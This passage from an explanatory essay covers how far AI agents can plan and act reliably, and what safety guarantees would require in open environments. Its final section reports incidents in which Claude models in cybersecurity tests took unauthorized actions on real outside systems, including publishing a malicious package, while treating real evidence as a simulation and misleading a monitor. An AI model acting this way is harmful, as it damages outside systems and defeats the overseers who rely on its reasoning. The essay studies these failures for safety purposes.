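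The fixed policy didn't search for plans that scored well, so the optimizer's curse can't explain the overestimate. The curse does appear in another of their experiments, where the agent generated several sets of orders and chose the one with the best predicted board. As the number of sets grew, the predicted gain kept rising but the real gain did not. When the world model received the opponents' real orders, choosing among ten sets worked nearly as well with the model as with the game's own rules.

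Background planning worked better. A policy trained on 1,000 successful real games succeeded 47.5% of the time. Adding 1,000 games played inside the world model raised this to 53.5%, close to the 54.0% from adding 1,000 real ones.

### A constant chance of failure

Language-model agents do not have to look ahead. Many simply act, read the result and continue, sometimes for hundreds of steps. The length of the tasks they can finish then depends on how often they make mistakes and what happens after each mistake.

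In the simplest model, each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing t steps is pᵗ. Setting this equal to a required success rate s gives the longest task the agent can manage:

t = ln s / ln p

| Success per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
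| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

An agent that makes mistakes a tenth as often can finish tasks ten times as long. For rollouts in an unstable system, making predictions ten times as accurate added only a fixed number of steps, because every earlier error kept growing. In these tasks, each step either succeeds or fails, and a successful step leaves no error for later steps to amplify.

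*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that small gains in accuracy are worth more than they seem. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks minor on a test of single steps, but it extends the task a model can complete half the time from 69 steps to 693.

### Mistakes that cause more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether p stays constant. They gave language models a list of words, each with a number. In every turn the model received one of the words and had to add its number to a running total. This requires no planning and no knowledge beyond the list. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, yet the best of them, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, made a mistake within 15 turns about half the time.

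The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy still fell as the turns went on. To find out why, they rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

Length alone made smaller models less accurate: even with a fully correct history, they did worse at turn 100 than at the start. Length barely affected models with more than 200 billion parameters. But all the models that answered without reasoning first, including the largest, got worse as the history contained more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and the likely continuation of a text full of mistakes is another mistake. Similarly, a cloned driver trained without DAgger's corrections tends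 to make more mistakes once it leaves the centre of the road.

Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before each answer didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce correct answers rather than likely text. Their context also left out their earlier reasoning, and they didn't refer back to their old answers. Deleting the history also helped the other models, but telling them to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

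Reasoning also made much longer runs possible. In 2025, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% success when it received all the words in a single turn. If its error rate was constant, it made about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

Self-conditioning doesn't shorten the horizons in the table above, because there the first mistake already fails the task. It matters in tasks where the agent can fix a mistake and continue, since an agent that makes more mistakes after the first one has more to fix. Fixing mistakes can greatly lengthen the horizon. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten before they do any harm, only one step in a thousand leaves lasting damage, and the 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to 693.

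### Tasks that take people hours

The research group METR measures a task's length by how long people need to complete it, because real tasks don't divide neatly into equal steps. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and ran AI agents on the same ones. For each agent, they fitted a curve of success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses a 50% success rate.

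In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues had measured horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Kwa and colleagues had attributed the earlier growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. The constant-failure model accounts for reliability but not for adapting to mistakes.

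The model nevertheless described the early data well. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) showed that success fell with task length roughly as if agents had a fixed chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. Under this model, the 50% time horizon is a half-life, and the 80% horizon is about a third as long.

Ord gave up the constant rate in 2026. Newer analyses had fitted a more flexible curve, called a Weibull curve, in which the chance of succeeding at a task of length t is

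exp(−(t/c)^κ)

where c sets the time scale. With κ = 1 the risk of failure is constant. With κ below 1, each further hour seems to carry less risk than the one before. The fits gave values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models.

The choice of curve matters most for anyone who needs high reliability. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 27 hours and a constant failure rate, it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of almost 9 hours and 99% of the time on tasks of about 23 minutes. With κ = 0.7, the task length drops to about 5 hours for 80% success and about 4 minutes for 99%.

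*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a κ below 1 in the curve of success against task length can't show that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 hours on the half of tasks that suit it and 1 hour on the half that don't. Its failure rate stays constant within each task. But its success across all tasks falls by 28% between length zero and 1 hour, and by only 7% between 10 hours and 11. The agent already fails at almost all long tasks that don't suit it, so making them longer changes little.

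Running each task twice can provide some of the missing information. If the failure rate within each task is constant, both runs succeed as often as a single run would on tasks twice as long. Zhao describes a separate analysis that used this kind of information from METR's repeated runs and found that the risk of failure rises as a task goes on. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents that make business decisions, also concludes that the risk accelerates.

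Even with repeated runs, METR's data can't show how lengthening a task affects success, because they contain no task at two different lengths. Using success rates on tasks of different lengths to estimate how an agent would fare over the course of one long task assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this assumption with two reasoning models on artificial tasks in which every step could be checked. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the steps that both versions shared, so a long task can be harder from its first step. The main cause seemed to be that longer tasks came with longer lists in the prompt.

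The horizons themselves are also less certain than their growth rate. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR had few very long tasks at the time, and that the human times for many of those were guesses. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied the assumptions about human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but that plausible errors could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

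Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder to achieve than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The long horizons apply to tasks whose results can be checked. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

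### Why a 27-hour task is not a 27-hour prediction

A time horizon describes the task horizon an agent can handle. It does not directly measure the planning horizon over which the agent's predictions are useful, and the two can differ greatly.

The lane vehicle is an extreme case. Its rollouts are reliable for only 7 steps, but its time horizon on a driving test would be unlimited because it measures its offset after every step.

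Software agents also get feedback as they work. They can run the program, read the error message, change a line and run it again. Each result replaces a prediction, so the agent only needs to be roughly right about what to try next. WebDreamer worked best when it looked one step ahead, even though its tasks took several steps. Qwen solved 90% of its household games even though two thirds of the objects it expected to find weren't there.

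An agent can also fail at a long task without making a wrong prediction. In Sinha and colleagues' adding task, the model was given all the words and numbers, and its failures came from mistakes in carrying out the steps.

The unit is also confusing, because twenty-seven hours is the time a skilled person would need. The agent might finish in one hour or fifty, and might take a hundred actions or ten thousand, so the figure can't be converted into a number of predicted steps.

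To measure how far ahead an agent predicts well, researchers would have to stop it from revising its plan as it sees results. The agent would write down k actions and the result it expects from each, carry them all out, and then compare the expected results with the real ones. In the Diplomacy replays, which come close to this test, plans failed far more often than the models predicted. Nobody can infer the outcome of such a test from an agent's time horizon. One agent might reach 27 hours by foreseeing most of what its code will do, and another by making many small mistakes and fixing each one when its code fails a test. METR would give both the same score, but only the first could be trusted with a task that allows a single attempt.

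## What a safety guarantee would require for an agent in an open environment

The lane vehicle's safety guarantee depends on a known state, fixed constraints, a bound on the one-step error, a backup controller and an invariant set, which together give the planner recursive feasibility. An agent that browses the web, writes code or pays a company's bills works in an open environment, where nobody can list in advance everything that might happen. Its designer has to find a substitute for each of those five things.

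### From the lane to the accounts department

Unlike the vehicle's state, which is one number, the state for an agent that pays a company's suppliers includes the invoices, the bank balance, what a manager agreed with a supplier by phone, and who really sent the email announcing new bank details. The agent sees only part of this. No check can account for a phone call that left no trace in the agent's files, just as the safety filter in the maze couldn't account for a block that the encoder had left out.

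A program can check the vehicle's main constraint, |x| ≤ 1. It can also check that the agent never pays more than $500 to a new account, because this rule concerns only the agent's own output. But the rule "never pay a fraudster" concerns the world outside the computer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that to verify a rule about outcomes, the designer needs a world model that predicts what each output leads to.

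The error bound has no obvious equivalent for written replies, which have no natural distance between them. The designer could instead count how often the model gets an important fact wrong, such as whether a payment will arrive by Friday. This count gives a bound only if later cases resemble those counted, and a fraudster will look for a case that doesn't. A low average error therefore protects against a fraudster no better than it protects against a planner that exploits the model.

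The backup controller and the invariant set are even harder to provide. The designer needs a simple procedure that prevents harm from whatever situation the agent has reached, and must know in which situations that procedure works.

### When stopping makes things worse

Stopping works as a backup when nothing gets worse while the agent is idle, so an agent drafting a report can stop at any point. Other agents need a backup that can take them to a safe state. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which can't simply switch off its controller in traffic.

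Software can have the same problem. Suppose a company keeps addresses in its customer table and asks an agent to move them to a separate table. The agent has to copy the addresses, switch the ordering program and then the shipping program to the new table, and delete the old addresses. If it stops after switching only the ordering program, customers' address changes go into the new table while the shipping program still reads the old one. At 50 changes an hour, stopping at 6 p.m. on Friday leaves 3,100 customers with a wrong shipping address by 8 a.m. on Monday. As with the lane vehicle without steering, the error keeps growing after the agent stops.

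A safety guarantee can't rely entirely on undoing the agent's actions. An agent can undo an action only if the system keeps enough information to reverse it and nobody has acted on the result. For example, restoring a database from Friday's backup brings back its old structure but erases every order placed since then, and it can't recall a parcel that has already shipped.

In a better plan, the agent first changes the ordering program to write each new address to both tables. It then copies the remaining addresses, compares the tables, and switches the shipping program. It can safely stop at any point because both programs always read up-to-date addresses. The invariant set is all the situations in which this is true. The backup controller does nothing. The migration takes longer and needs more storage, much as a tube uses up part of the lane. A wrong prediction now does less damage, although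 the agent's predictions are no better than before.

The last step, deleting the old addresses, is still irreversible. The company can give the agent a database account that has no permission to delete, and this restriction works however wrong the agent's model is. Listing every action that needs such a restriction is harder. For example, nobody can unsend an email, though sending one looks trivial. Some emergencies also call for an irreversible action, such as cancelling a stolen payment card, and an agent without the permission can't take it.

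The agent could ask a person before it deletes anything. The answer may take hours, so the agent must first reach a state where it can safely wait. The person also needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent. If the agent compared the wrong tables and found that they match, someone who reads only its summary may approve the deletion.

### A proof about a model

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a general version of the control engineer's method, which they call guaranteed safe AI and divide into three parts. The world model describes how the agent's outputs affect its surroundings, and people may write it by hand instead of training it. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the agent meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it fails to. For the lane vehicle, the world model is its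 equation with the limit on w, the specification is the limits on position and steering, and the tube argument is the proof. The agent can be an opaque neural network, because the verifier can check each output before it takes effect.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. Level 1 of 5 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, which would include most learned models that agents plan with today. Level 3 requires human experts to audit the whole model, and level 4 requires a proof that it is a sound simplification of the laws of physics.

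However rigorous the proof, it holds only as far as the model does. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that the verifier has proved safe for n steps is really safe with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

With ε = 0.0001, this is 90% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 10,000. A better verifier can't raise these figures.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend watching for signs that the model is wrong and switching to the backup when they appear. A self-driving car, for example, would have a full set of rules for the situations its model covers, and a smaller set that the backup follows everywhere else. They also suggest approving an agent for a limited period. If the verifier can't approve it again at the end, the agent shuts down or moves to a safe mode.

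*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, describes a way to shorten the check much further, using a verifier that works like a safety filter and may need to look only two steps ahead. The shorter check makes verification easier but relies entirely on the backup, and in the first version of the address migration the only backup was to stop.

### Giving the most worried theory a veto

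A designer who doesn't know which world model is right can keep several. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) assume that one of the candidate theories is right, but that no one knows which. Averaging the theories' estimates of harm could give too low a figure, because the wrong theories could outweigh the right one. The highest estimate can't be lower than the right theory's, but relying on it would let one absurd theory block every action. The method therefore removes theories that the data have made implausible, then uses the highest estimate among the rest.

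The guardrail uses Bayes' rule to update each theory's probability after every observation, then ranks the theories by probability. It keeps a theory if that theory's probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The guardrail refuses an action if the chance of harm under any remaining theory exceeds a set limit.

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance that the action causes harm |
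|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 2% |
| C | 1% | 60% |

The average chance of harm is 0.87%. With α = 0.05, theory C drops out, and the highest estimated chance of harm among the remaining theories is 2%. With α = 0.005, theory C stays, and the highest estimate is 60%. If the limit is 5%, the agent may act when α is 0.05 but not when it is 0.005.

According to the theorem, if α is less than δ times the true theory's starting probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays on the committee at every step. Because the true theory generates the data, the chance that its probability ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. If it never falls that low, it always exceeds α, which is enough to keep the theory on the committee because the probabilities of all the theories sum to 1.

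This guarantee doesn't require exchangeable data, and its confidence level doesn't fall as the run gets longer. But the small risks the guardrail permits still add up over many actions.

The main drawback is excessive caution. If the agent starts with a million equally likely theories and the designer wants 99% confidence, α must be below one in 100 million, and a theory can block actions until the data have almost completely ruled it out. Bengio and colleagues saw this effect in a simulated game with ten slot machines and 1,024 possible theories about their payouts, where a reward above a certain threshold caused an explosion. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and the agent often died. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged the theories' predictions,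 sometimes better and sometimes worse.

The theorem also requires the true theory to be one of the candidates. A game with 1,024 possibilities meets this condition by construction, but nobody can list every theory about a company and its customers. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a commentary on the paper, accepts the main results, so the dispute is about whether a real system can satisfy their assumptions.

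One difficulty is that, as long as the system records harm correctly, data can't distinguish a theory about when harm happens from a theory about when the system records it. Both theories then remain under consideration, and if one of them counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. Bengio and colleagues list other problems as open. In practice, a neural network would have to estimate the probabilities of harm, and an agent that proposes many actions might find one whose danger the network underestimates. That would be another case of model exploitation, because the safety check is itself a learned model.

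### No adequate model of people

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that guaranteed safe AI only shifts the difficulty to showing that the world model matches reality, and would rather work out directly what could go wrong. The objection is strongest where people and institutions are involved, because no known equations predict how a customer will react to an email or whether a regulator will change a rule.

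Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the model can list a range of possible behaviours instead of predicting what people will do. The verifier then has to show that the agent is safe under all of them. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls such a model a sound overapproximation, meaning that it may be vague but is never false. For example, a model that only gives 50 degrees as a temperature's upper limit can support a proof about overheating without predicting the temperature.

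This works well if the agent can keep the rule by itself, as with the $500 limit, which holds whatever the supplier does. But if the rule is that no customer may lose money because of the agent's advice, and the model allows customers to do anything with that advice, no advice is guaranteed to satisfy the rule. Narrowing the range of behaviours in the model requires evidence about what people won't do, and the guarantee then depends on that evidence.

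The defenders accept much of this. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends the method for scientifically well-understood areas, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but describes it as unpromising for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This doesn't follow, because an agent can complete long tasks without an accurate long-range model by correcting its mistakes along the way, as METR's time horizons illustrate. Even an agent with such a model might not hold it in a form that people can audit.

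Work since then has moved towards narrower targets. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme called Safeguarded AI, led by David Dalrymple. It originally planned a general-purpose workflow for applying the method, but ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists that part as cancelled. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that building specialised AI systems was no longer the best use of the money because frontier AI had advanced so quickly. The programme now focuses on open-source tools that fleets of AI agents can use to produce formally verified code, control systems and models.

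Code is a good place to start because its specification can often be exact. For instance, a program translated from one language to another should give the same outputs as the original. A proof of this would help the agent that migrates the database, but it wouldn't show that the company needed the addresses moved.

Other researchers are working on the learned parts. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), a research agenda rather than a working system, proposes that agents build a symbolic summary of their world model as they learn it. A verifier could then reason about the summary and measure how far it departs from the model. LawZero, a research organisation where Bengio works, has published a safety case for a predictor whose training gives it no incentive to influence the events it predicts. Such a predictor could estimate harm without pursuing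 goals of its own, but its estimates would still depend on whether it considered the right theories.

### Told that the internet was a simulation

An assessment Anthropic published in September 2026 shows what can happen when a premise is wrong. It covers four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were asked to find a hidden piece of information on a practice target and told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

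In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 outside systems installed it. Its written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model the outputs it had received, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated incoming evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. It explained away most of the remaining evidence. In one instance, it described the security scanners that installed its package as part of a realistic simulation.

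The false premise was only part of the cause. Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model committed to publishing the package and added clearer signs that the internet was real. The model wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of replays before the change and 88% after, but it went ahead about equally often, in roughly 45%. It abandoned that route only when a message stated outright that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays. Anthropic attributes the incidents to both recklessness and biased reasoning.

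Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake by assuming that its target, which it recognised as a real company, was part of the exercise. In replays, further evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice that access wasn't permitted cut the rate at which the model interacted with the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

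The incidents also show how a backup can fail. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task after it became impossible, but the command for quitting didn't work. The model tried to quit seven more times and later broke into an outside system. In a replay, Anthropic gave another model a working exit, and that model gave up within four turns in every run that started from the point where its original target had shut down.

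Reminders quickly became less effective. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a message restating which systems were in scope came immediately before its next action, but in 40% when the same message came three turns earlier.

A monitor that read only Mythos 5's actions flagged about half of them. When it also read the reasoning, it flagged only about 1%, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. An agent's explanation could similarly mislead a person who relies on it to approve actions.

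In simulated tests modelled on the incidents, two newer models still took a severely harmful action in about a third of runs (31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1), compared with 82% for Mythos 5. They did so only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in these tests.

### Why a shorter horizon would not have helped

Planning fewer steps ahead limits the errors that build up from one prediction to the next, but it doesn't correct a premise that was wrong before the first prediction. Suppose the lane agent's camera reports the right-hand edge of the lane as the centre. There is no wind, the factor of 1.1 is exactly right, and the agent plans one step ahead and measures its position after every step. At the true centre, the camera reads −1, so the agent steers right as hard as it can. The vehicle moves to 0.4, then 0.84, then 1.1, which is outside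 the lane. The camera now reads 0.1, so the agent believes it is almost at the centre.

Each prediction differed from the next reading by 0.1, which is within the agent's error bound, so a monitor that compares the two would not have flagged a problem. Only a check that doesn't rely on the camera, such as a sensor that detects the painted edge, would have caught the error.

Mythos 5 also received a new observation after every action, but many commands return the same result on a real system as on a good copy. Where the results differed, the model explained the difference away. Planning fewer steps ahead would not have changed that interpretation. It could even have removed a reason to stop, since the harm to other people came after a command's immediate result.

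Limits outside the agent don't depend on how it interprets its surroundings. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. But the people running the tests had also wrongly assumed that the environments were isolated. Anthropic has since added monitors that halt a test when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet.
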